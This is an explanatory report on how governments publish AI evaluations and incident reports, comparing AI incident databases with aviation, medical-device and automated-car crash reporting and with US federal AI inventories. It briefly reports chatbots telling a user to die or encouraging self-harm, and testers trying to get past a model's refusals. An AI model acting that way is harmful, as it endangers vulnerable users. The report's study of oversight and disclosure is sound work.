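# Public Reporting of Government AI Evaluations and AI Incidents

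## What public reporting on AI models and incidents is for

Governments learn about the dangers of AI systems mainly by testing models and collecting accounts of harm that systems have caused. Public reporting means letting people outside government and the companies concerned read some or all of these test results and accounts. How much they may read varies by country and over time. In 2026, for example, the United States moved much of its review of the most capable models into classified or unpublished channels.

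### Evaluations, incidents and near misses

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. A tester might give a model a series of hacking exercises and count how many it solves, or try to get past its refusal to help with a weapon. A pre-deployment test is one done before the developer releases the model to the public. Government testers focus on frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time.

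The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that sets common standards for its member countries, published a definition of an AI incident in May 2024. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, "directly or indirectly", to harm. The harm can be injury or damage to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead" to any of these harms. The definition of an incident is broad enough to cover both a recruitment tool that unlawfully screens out older applicants and a driverless car that hits a pedestrian.

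Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define the terms differently. They use "hazard" only for a flaw in the system itself, and "incident" for both events that did harm and near misses, which could have done harm but did not. In plainer usage, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and a near miss is one in which it could have. Near misses matter because they are so common that counting only harmful events would discard most of the evidence about what goes wrong. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm.

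### Rules, findings and decisions

A government review of an AI model follows rules about which models developers should submit, when they should submit them, and what the testers look for. The review's findings are what the testers observed. Officials use those findings to decide, for example, whether to let a release go ahead, ask for changes, or limit the model to chosen users.

People arguing about secrecy often treat findings, rules and decisions as one thing, although a good reason to withhold one is seldom a good reason to withhold the others. A finding may contain working instructions for an attack, but a rule on how many weeks before release a developer should hand over its model does not. Readers need the rules to tell what the testers left out, and the findings to tell whether a decision fitted the evidence.

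American law already treats the three differently. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), federal agencies must publish their procedures and generally applicable rules in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. They must also post the final opinions and orders from cases they adjudicate. They release most other records, which would normally include test results, only when someone asks. An agency may not penalise a person under a rule that it should have published but did not, unless that person had actual notice of it, so a company with a private copy can be bound by a rule that the public has never seen.

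### Five purposes

People want public reporting for several reasons, and the reasons call for different information.

- Learning from failures. Wei and Heim point to a US directory of dam incidents, filled by federal programmes, engineers, professional bodies and private collectors, which gives dam engineers a common record of what has gone wrong.
- Checking the evaluator's methods. Suppose an institute reports that a model refused nine in ten requests for dangerous help; an outside researcher who has the requests can see whether a real attacker would have worded them that way.
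- Holding companies and officials to account. Once US mining companies had to report their safety records to investors, fewer miners got hurt, a case that Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, cite.
- Letting users and buyers choose. A parent can look up a toy on the OECD's Global Portal on Product Recalls, which, as Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, explain, gathers the recalls that government authorities issue.
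- Letting harmed people seek a remedy. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises the residents of certain postcodes; an applicant who learns of the pattern has grounds for a complaint, and one who does not has only a refusal.

A document written for one audience tends to leave out what the others need, so publication does not automatically serve all five. US securities filings, for example, are public and compulsory, and companies face liability for misleading statements in them, but a risk is reportable only if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved. In half the cases, the company had not disclosed that type of risk before the incident and did not disclose it in its next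 filing. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and attacks, but for only 2% of harms to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power.

In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, disclosed a matching type of risk in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish media by 60 to 80%, and Alphabet disclosed no matching risk. The headline figure, that 50% of incidents have no matching disclosure, depends on how closely an incident and a disclosure have to correspond. If a company gets credit for disclosing any AI harm, the share drops to 26%, which is still substantial.

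### What a confidential report to an agency can do

Confidentiality often helps when the aim is to learn from incidents. People who have made a mistake are reluctant to describe it to someone who can punish them. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. After reviewing nine US industries, Wei and Heim conclude that schemes meant for both learning and punishment are rare because the two aims require conflicting designs: a voluntary scheme gets few reports if those who file expect a fine. They suggest that policymakers who want both may need two separate systems.

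Lessons from incidents have to be shared outside the organisation that records them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) warns that if incident records stay inside the company that developed the AI, outsiders can neither analyse them nor hold the company responsible. Much the same would be true of an agency that files reports and passes nothing on.

A confidential report can also help hold a company to account if the agency receiving it has enforcement powers. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study of US states that required firms to report data breaches to the state attorney general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and firms there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%. This is decent evidence that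 a duty to report to an enforcer changes behaviour, though it does not show that keeping the reports confidential helped.

Wei and Heim note that regulators sometimes have a motive to avoid collecting reports that would reflect badly on them. If only the agency can read the reports, nobody outside can find out that it failed to act on a warning or that its own tests were poor. Confidential reports also can't help buyers choose or injured people bring claims until the agency issues a warning or a recall. Manufacturers have used protective orders and confidential settlements in court to keep product defects from the public, so the next person hurt by the same defect has to build a case from scratch.

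### Levels of access

Governments have more than two options. The table sets out the usual ones, from the most open to the most closed.

| Level | Who can read it | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Anyone | Potentially all five purposes, if the document contains what each needs |
| Redacted publication | Anyone, except for the passages the publisher removes | Most purposes, though readers cannot judge what the gaps hide |
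| Aggregated summary | Anyone, but only as totals or general findings | Spotting trends; little use to a buyer or an injured person |
| Access for vetted researchers | Approved outsiders, usually with limits on what they may publish | Checking methods and studying causes |
| Confidential filing | The receiving agency and those with whom it may share | Learning inside government, and enforcement against companies |
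| Classified filing | People with a security clearance and a need to know | The same, within a smaller circle and under threat of criminal penalties for disclosure |

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents confidentially to market surveillance authorities, not to the public, as Allmendinger and colleagues note. A single review can also combine several levels of disclosure, such as public rules and classified findings.

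Wei and Heim distinguish open reports from confidential ones, in which the recipient knows the reporter's name and protects it, and from anonymous ones, in which only the reporter knows it. An agency can promise a worried engineer confidentiality and still publish a full account of what the engineer saw. If a report is anonymous, investigators may be unable to ask the reporter follow-up questions.

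### How a freedom-of-information request works

A freedom-of-information request lets an outsider ask for a record that an agency has not published. Under FOIA, anyone may apply, regardless of citizenship, by describing the records they want. Agency staff search for the records, remove whatever falls under one of the law's nine exemptions, and release the rest. FOIA Wiki's *Releasing Records* describes a "duty to segregate" exempt text from the remainder, so an agency cannot withhold a whole file because one paragraph is secret. The agency has 20 working days to decide whether to comply, or longer in unusual circumstances. If it refuses, the requester has at least 90 days to appeal to the head of the agency, and can then sue in a federal district court. The judge reviews the case afresh and may read the disputed records in private, and the agency has to justify withholding them.

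Agencies respond more slowly than the statute requires. The Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026) reports a record 1.7 million requests in fiscal year 2025. Agencies decided roughly 825,000 requests on their substance, releasing the records in full in 18.9% of those cases and in part in 74.8%. Simple requests took 49 days on average, and the backlog grew by 27% to 339,671. These totals are a weak guide to how agencies would handle a request for AI test results, since the Department of Homeland Security alone received 60% of all requests. FOIA also has two limits that matter a great deal for AI. It covers only records that federal agencies hold, which excludes a test report that never leaves the developer. Requesters must also describe the records they want, which is hard if they do not know the records exist.

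### What incident databases can replace

Volunteers and intergovernmental bodies have built public records of AI incidents without the power to compel reports. The AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts submissions from anyone, and human editors decide which to include. In 2026 it held 1,460 incidents, according to Mengesha and colleagues. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

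The monitor is larger because it is mostly automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. An article published more than four days after an event is likely to be recorded as a separate event, so the monitor counts some incidents more than once. The OECD does not verify the news reports and acknowledges that the monitor probably captures only some of what happens. It plans to let people submit incidents directly, using a common form with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory.

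Both databases therefore depend mostly on the press. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters an incident must pass to be included: someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it, and then the database must pick up the report and find that it fits the definition. A shocking reply from an American chatbot passes easily, but a slow, diffuse harm to poor people in a country where few write in English usually does not. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, found that every report came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and that the child's own account survived in none of them. Press attention also distorts trends in the number of recorded incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that entries in the AI Incident Database rise when AI is in the news, and that coverage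 may thin out as AI becomes routine.

Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, with an estimated two cases of harm, and 12 entries for 2025, with an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 concerned individual people and three were reports of safety tests, so nearly the whole estimate must come from the other three, which were composite stories. One of those drew on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. A single company disclosure can evidently account for more cases than all of reporters' case-by-case work. Such disclosures are scarce, however. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents they studied.

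The databases are still useful because they give researchers a lower bound for many kinds of harm and a stock of cases to classify, and they are free to read. They contain much less information about causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* gives the example of a chatbot that insulted minorities. Analysts working from public information could only attribute the insults to "distributional bias". With the developer's records, they might have learned whether the problem was in the instructions to the people who rated the model's answers during training. Reports can also take months to enter a database, according to *Scheming in the wild* (2026). The databases depend on few volunteers; for example, the AI Incident Database's lead editor has contributed more than half of its reports. Editors who work from news stories have almost no way to learn of a near miss that stayed inside a company, or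 of an evaluation that nobody published.

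## Accident reporting for aircraft, medical devices and automated cars

American regulators had to decide how much of an accident report to publish long before anyone tested a frontier AI model. Aviation officials promised pilots confidentiality and published their reports with the names removed. The Food and Drug Administration kept a public database of medical device reports and, for about two decades, a second collection that few outsiders knew about. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration publishes a monthly file on crashes of automated cars, in which companies can redact the description of the crash.

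### Aviation: confidential names, public narratives

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous approach clearance. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and barely cleared the ground. United warned its own crews, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

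The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted such warnings to reach other airlines, but it also licenses pilots and can punish them. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article by the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), the FAA recognised that this role would discourage people from using a reporting system it ran. It therefore asked the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, to design and run the system at the FAA's expense. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976. NASA's safety bulletin *CALLBACK* lists the system's four principles: voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent.

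A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant who has seen or made a mistake can send NASA an account of it, with their name and contact details on a detachable strip. Analysts read the account and may phone the reporter with questions. Only then does NASA date-stamp the strip and mail it back, keeping no record of the name. This confidentiality doesn't cover reports of accidents and crimes, which NASA passes to the authorities with the name attached.

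The returned strip works as a receipt. FAA rules bar the agency from using a report to NASA as evidence against the person who sent it. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it may still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, provided that the pilot

- broke the rule by accident and committed no crime,
- was not in an accident and was not unqualified to fly,
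- has had no violation on record in the previous five years, and
- filed the report within ten days.

A pilot who strays into closed airspace therefore has a strong personal reason to write to NASA that week.

NASA then publishes the reporters' own narratives in its *ASRS Database Online*, without identifying details and with codes that analysts add so that users can search by type of event. NASA does not verify the reports, and nobody can calculate an accident rate from them because people choose whether to submit a report. But a researcher can find fifty accounts of crews misreading the same kind of instruction and see why it happens.

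NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1976 and now receives roughly 100,000 a year. This shows that people will report their own errors in large numbers when offered confidentiality and protection from penalties. It is weaker evidence that confidentiality is the reason, because NASA offered both from the start. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF, 2026) similarly claims that crews disclose more to its own reporting programme when a report cannot lead to enforcement, but it does not compare them with crews who lacked that protection.

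Denmark comes closer to a before-and-after test. In 2001 a new law protected air traffic controllers from punishment for incidents they reported, and exempted the reports from freedom-of-information requests. Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, had been receiving about 15 reports a year. In the first year under the new law it received more than 900. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large increase, but the law also made reporting compulsory, so we cannot tell how much each change contributed.

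The evidence therefore supports the whole package of protections better than it supports secrecy alone, and it gives little support to hiding the content of reports. NASA has published narratives for decades without deterring people from reporting, because it promised to protect their names.

### Medical devices: the reports that went elsewhere

Unlike NASA, which relies on trust, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers and hospitals to report. A manufacturer must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that one of its devices may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone, so the law covers many near misses. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries within ten working days, while doctors and patients may report voluntarily.

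The FDA removes patients' names and puts the reports in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Anyone can search it by product or company and read the reports. The FDA receives more than two million reports each year and warns that they can be incomplete, inaccurate or biased, and that the number of reports does not show how often a device fails.

From the late 1990s the FDA also let some manufacturers stop filing individual reports about problems it considered well understood. Under this arrangement, which the FDA called alternative summary reporting, companies sent periodic summaries that the agency kept in an internal collection outside MAUDE. In March 2019 the journalist Christina Jewett revealed in Kaiser Health News that companies had filed at least 1.1 million reports in this way since 2016. For 2016, MAUDE held 84 reports of malfunctions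 in surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue during operations, while the internal collection held nearly 10,000.

A surgeon who looked up staplers in MAUDE would have concluded that they rarely failed. MAUDE looked complete, and its search page did not show how many reports on a product were kept elsewhere. In one respect this was worse than having no public database, because a surgeon with nothing to search would at least have known to look for another source.

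The same month the story came out, the FDA told doctors that it had received more than 41,000 reports about staplers between 2011 and March 2018, including 366 deaths. By the end of June it had closed the programme and released the old files, which contained 5.7 million reports going back to 1999. In 2021 it moved staplers for internal use into a stricter regulatory class. The FDA had held most of this information for years and had the power to act on it, so the timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that publicity prompted it to act.

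Manufacturers may still bundle similar malfunctions into quarterly summaries. The newer scheme excludes deaths and serious injuries, however, and the summaries go into MAUDE.

Another gap is in what reports about AI-enabled devices contain. Jessica Handley and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2024) read 429 MAUDE reports about devices that use machine learning. They judged that AI might have contributed to 108 of the events, but for another 148, about a third of the total, the reports held too little information to tell. Boris Babic and colleagues (2025), in the same journal, linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a group of 823 AI-enabled devices, with a few products accounting for most of the reports. They argue that categories written for conventional devices miss the ways a learned model fails, for instance when it is used on patients unlike those in its training data.

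The small number of reports about AI devices is poor evidence that they are safe, because their errors can go unnoticed. A nurse can notice and report an infusion pump that stops, but software that misses a tumour on a scan keeps running, and the radiologist may never find out.

### Automated cars: how the reporting order works

Before 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, had no reliable way to learn that a car had been steering itself when it crashed. Manufacturers sent quarterly reports on deaths and injuries, but these did not identify cars with automation, and a company had to report a death only if someone had alleged a defect. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) addressed this by requiring named companies to report crashes directly. It named 108 companies, according to *Hands Off No More* (2021), a briefing by the law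 firm Jones Day. By May 2026 it named 106. Drivers and car owners have no duties under the order.

The order covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver-assistance systems. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving in at least some conditions. A Level 2 system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the human has to keep watching the road. Tesla's Autopilot is the best-known example.

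NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, requires companies to report a crash that meets three conditions. The crash must have happened on a public road in the United States. The system must have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it, so a company still has to report if the software handed control back at the last moment. The crash must also have been serious enough, with a stricter reporting rule for automated driving than for driver assistance.

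The reporting period begins when the company receives notice, which can be a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit, even if the company has not verified it. A company that fails to report or reports untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA relaxed several thresholds on 16 June 2025.

| Event | Before 16 June 2025 | Since then |
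|---|---|---|
| Someone dies, goes to hospital, or is hit while on foot, a bicycle or a motorcycle | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days |
| An airbag deploys | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle is towed away, automated driving | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle is towed away, driver assistance | Within five days | No report for this reason alone |
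| Any other crash, automated driving | Monthly report of every crash | Monthly report if damage probably exceeds $1,000, the car hit something, or no other vehicle was involved |
| A month with no crashes | Monthly statement to that effect | Nothing |

The changes were milder than some had feared. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, another law firm's briefing, describes speculation early in the second Trump administration that NHTSA would repeal the order. The agency explained its reasons for the changes in a 2026 filing, *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. It said the one-day deadline had forced companies to keep staff on call at weekends, though its follow-up often began several days later. It added that most companies contacted it directly about the worst crashes anyway. NHTSA estimated the total annual paperwork at 19,208 hours,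 down from 31,319.

That is a fair argument for the longer deadline, but dropping tow-away crashes is harder to defend on the same grounds, because it removes a group of driver-assistance crashes from the record, some violent enough to disable a car. It also means a fall in reported crashes after June 2025 may reflect the new rules rather than safer cars.

NHTSA received fourteen comments when it sought to renew the order in 2026, and most supported renewal but asked for changes. In a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency kept the order unchanged. It declined to collect reports of near misses because of the extra work for industry, and declined to require independent checks because they would delay the reports. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give the public another chance to comment. Otherwise, the order runs for three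 years from April 2025.

### What the public files contain

Each month NHTSA posts spreadsheets that anyone can download. For each crash, they give details including the company, car model, month, place, road surface and type of object struck. NHTSA withholds the day of the month and the last six digits of the vehicle identification number to protect privacy.

The crash counts are a misleading way to rank companies. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that hosts the files, warns that a manufacturer whose cars send back detailed data will learn of more crashes than one that relies on customers to report them. Companies also do not have to disclose how many miles their cars drive. Commenters asked for mileage in 2026, but NHTSA refused, saying the order was meant to flag possible defects, not to compare companies.

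A company can also ask to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative, which is the written account of what happened. To hide part of a narrative, the company brackets the words it considers confidential and sends NHTSA's lawyers a letter justifying the claim. NHTSA tells companies to keep such claims narrow, but it treats the bracketed words as confidential until its chief counsel rules on the claim. A company can therefore keep a whole narrative secret until the ruling by bracketing all of it.

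### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day, as the one-day rule required, but left the dragging out of both that report and its ten-day update. Lawyers hired by Cruise to investigate later found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, after state officials learned of the part of the video that showed the dragging. Cruise agreed in 2024 to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty, and it paid another $500,000 in a criminal case in which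 it admitted filing a false report.

The company could have filled in most of the boxes on the form accurately without revealing the worst part of this crash, that the car dragged the pedestrian. The boxes would have shown that she was hit and injured while the automated system was engaged. The dragging belonged in the form's narrative. It came out because the crash happened on a city street and there was video of it. A regulator that receives only the company's own account will not always have video. NHTSA says it checks reports against police records, press stories and complaints, which helps when there was something for the police or the press to see.

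Late reports are a more ordinary problem. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla for submitting crash reports late, some of them in a single batch (NHTSA, 2025). Tesla told the agency that a fault in its data collection had caused the delays and that the fault had been fixed.

### One crash record, before and after

Tesla also used the confidentiality rule far more heavily than its competitors. It began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, and for almost a year it redacted the narrative in every crash report on its automated driving system. Electrek, a trade site that has often criticised Tesla on this point, reports in *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* that every other operator of such systems had published detailed accounts. Tesla argued that competitors could use the narratives to judge its progress and that publishing them would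 hurt it financially. In May 2026 it refiled its old reports with all 17 narratives unredacted.

Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-11507* is a copy of one of these records and lets readers compare the two versions. Tesla stated that the update made no material change other than removing the redaction.

| Field | Public version until May 2026 | Public version since |
|---|---|---|
| Month and place | July 2025, Austin, Texas | The same |
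| Vehicle | 2026 Tesla Model Y | The same |
| System | Automated driving, engaged | The same |
| Speed before the crash | 0 mph | The same |
| Outcome | Property damage, no injury reported | The same |
| Narrative | "[REDACTED, MAY CONTAIN CONFIDENTIAL BUSINESS INFORMATION]" | The Tesla was waiting at a red light when an SUV behind it rolled forward and hit it. A safety monitor was in the car, with no passengers |

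It is hard to see what a competitor could learn from the bottom row. The missing text would have cleared Tesla's software of blame.

According to the narrative for a second crash that July, a Tesla would not move, the safety monitor asked for help, and an employee driving the car remotely took it over a kerb and into a metal fence. The open fields for this crash showed a car with its automated system engaged hitting a fixed object at 8 mph and causing a minor injury, which looks like a software error. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* singled out this crash and a similar one from January 2026, in which a remote operator hit a construction barricade. The form has a field for who was driving, but Electrek (2026) found that Tesla did not enter a remote operator there until after a later crash in Houston.

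Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, found that another road user hit the Tesla in eight of the 17 cases, the automated Tesla hit something such as a pole, a chain or a dog in seven, and a remote operator was driving in two. While the narratives were hidden, reporters could do little more than count crashes. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*, from February 2026, gave the number of crashes, the injuries, and whether the cars had hit vehicles or objects, but readers could not tell whether the robotaxis' driving was to blame.

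Tesla has continued to publish at least some robotaxi narratives. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from September 2026, in which a car in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph and a passenger reported seeking medical care.

Driver-assistance crashes are far more numerous. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, calculates that Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 driver-assistance crash reports, about 85% of the industry's total, and has redacted the narrative in 99.9% of them. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. Tesla's share may be large simply because its customers use driver assistance more and its cars report crashes better.

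Lambert has been matching the redacted crash reports by hand to fatal accidents in the local press, using the city, vehicle, speed and time, which are still public. Some of the families and local reporters may not have known that the car was steering itself. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, describes one such death, that of Phillip Eastman, a Pennsylvania school board member. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two more, in which Teslas with driver assistance engaged had stopped in live traffic lanes for reasons that Tesla redacted.

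Consumer groups have asked NHTSA to stop these redactions. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects that the order lets companies redact details that may be critical. It cites the organisation's own survey, in which 89% of Americans said that self-driving car companies should have to report safety incidents to regulators. That finding supports mandatory reporting but does not show whether people want the reports published. NHTSA replied in its May 2026 notice that federal law forbids it to release confidential business information, even to state governments, and that it would keep reviewing what companies had marked confidential.

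### What carries over to frontier models

The NASA arrangement would suit AI company employees, who have much the same reasons as pilots to fear punishment, but hiding the source of a report would be harder. Thousands of crews fly the same routes in the same aircraft, whereas only a few companies build frontier models, and perhaps a dozen people at one of them ran the test described in the report. Readers might be able to identify the author of a published account even with every name removed.

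Aviation warnings also stay useful for years, because an airport approach that causes one crew to make a mistake can do the same to another. AI developers replace their models every few months, and a flaw in one model may be gone from the next or come back in a different form. Reports on AI would therefore have to circulate faster to do as much good, and readers would have to be more careful about what they inferred from old ones.

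AI reports differ from these accident reports most in how readers could misuse them. An account of how a tester got a model to produce a working cyberattack may teach readers to do the same, whereas nobody can use an account of a misread landing clearance to bring down an airliner. The case for withholding parts of such an AI report is therefore much stronger than Tesla's case for withholding the detail that an SUV was at a red light. The car order's bracket rule, which makes a company mark the particular words it wants to protect, would be a sensible way to do this if someone ruled promptly on the claims. The stapler affair suggests a simple further precaution, which is for the publisher to state how many reports it is withholding and on what subject.

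Legislators who write incident-reporting duties for frontier developers also have to consider how the worst omissions in the older systems were discovered. Cruise's crash happened on a city street and was captured on video. Lambert could match Tesla's redacted records to local news because the police had closed a road and someone had died. A model that misbehaves during a company's internal test leaves no physical evidence for outsiders to find.

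## Public registers of the AI that governments use

People who lose a benefit or are refused a visa seldom know whether software played a part in the decision, which makes it hard to challenge. Several governments therefore publish registers of the AI systems that public bodies run, sometimes with an assessment of each system's risks. A register entry can appear before anything has gone wrong, unlike a crash report. But agencies describe their own systems and usually rate the risks themselves.

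### The American inventories

In December 2020 President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which required federal agencies to list their uses of AI every year. Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later in the Advancing American AI Act. The early lists had gaps and errors. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, found that 20 agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, but only five had given complete information on every use. Two agencies had listed software that they later decided was not AI.

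The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, tightened the rules in March 2024 under President Biden with memorandum M-24-10, which required safeguards for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) also required agencies to supply figures on uses they did not list individually. In April 2025 the second Trump administration replaced M-24-10 with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. The new memorandum kept the inventories and most of the safeguards but merged the two risk categories into one, "high-impact" AI.

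OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets out the form agencies fill in for each use of AI. They give its name, purpose, stage of development, outputs, launch date and vendor. They also describe the training or test data, and state whether the system involves personal information and which demographic variables it uses. For a high-impact system in full operation, they answer nine more questions, including whether anyone has tested it, whether an independent reviewer has looked at it, and how a person can appeal.

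Several kinds of AI need no individual entry:

- anything run by the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies
- components of national security systems elsewhere in government
- basic and applied research, unless it is meant to produce a tool for the agency or already influences decisions about individuals
- everyday uses such as transcribing meetings or drafting documents, which agencies certify by category unless the use is high-impact.

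Agencies may also remove a use from the public copy if the law allows it, for example under a FOIA exemption. They must still publish whatever fields they can, and OMB forbids them to withhold an entry to hide a violation of law or avoid embarrassment. However, they don't have to publish a count of all the uses they withhold, only of those for which they have waived a safeguard. Like the surgeons who searched MAUDE, readers of an inventory therefore cannot tell how much is missing.

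### What the latest inventory contains

*Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank Brookings, counts more than 3,600 uses of AI at 41 agencies in 2025, up from 710 in 2023. Agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact. Nearly 60% of the uses with a known status had not got beyond a pilot.

The totals are uncertain. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 3,611 uses for 2025, but attributes them to 56 agencies, and 1,757 for 2024. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives roughly 2,133 for 2024, which fits Brookings' growth rate of 69%. Part of the growth came from changes in reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mostly because it began to list research projects, the agency told the trade site FedScoop for *Disclosed government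 AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

### Who decides what is high-impact

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. OMB lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact, including identifying criminal suspects, diagnosing patients, assessing immigrants, screening job applicants and detecting benefit fraud. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place for high-impact AI or stop using it.

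Agencies also have several ways to avoid the safeguards. Limited pilots are exempt. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, but must then tell OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and recertify the waiver every year. Deciding that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact is much easier. An official sends the chief AI officer a written explanation, which OMB sees only if it asks. M-25-21 calls for public summaries of both these decisions and waivers, but the 2025 reporting instructions explain only how to publish waivers.

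Agencies have mostly taken the easier route of ruling that a use is not high-impact, rather than issuing a waiver. The 2025 inventory contains 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then ruled were not, according to FedScoop. Waivers are rare. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes the Energy Department as one of the only agencies using one. That waiver covers a document-search tool at Los Alamos that the department does not class as high-impact.

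Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of the uses that agencies had called rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, 175 became high-impact and 32 lost their special status, including nine law-enforcement tools at the Justice Department. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Most of these uses kept a special status, but the new wording gave agencies a ready reason to remove it. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* reports that the Department of Homeland Security was also downgrading uses before the wording changed. It first classed 33% of its 2024 uses as affecting rights or safety, then downgraded several immigration tools and ended at about 20%.

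Some threshold is reasonable, since an appeal process for every search tool would waste effort, but this one is hard to apply consistently. Two Justice Department offices listed what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one classified it as high-impact. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden-era policy, told FedScoop it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. OMB acknowledges in M-25-21 that AI can create risks when it "merely informs" a decision.

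The consequences are clearest in policing and benefits. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a Palantir tool called ELITE (Enhanced Lead Identification & Targeting for Enforcement) to pull information from records such as warrants. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that Homeland Security ruled the tool not high-impact because its output is limited to standardised addresses. Even with that limit, a wrong address could send officers to the wrong home.

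The Small Business Administration's inspector general concluded that a pilot AI system for detecting fraud in pandemic loans was high-impact. Managers disagreed, even though the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent. The pilot was not in the agency's inventory, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

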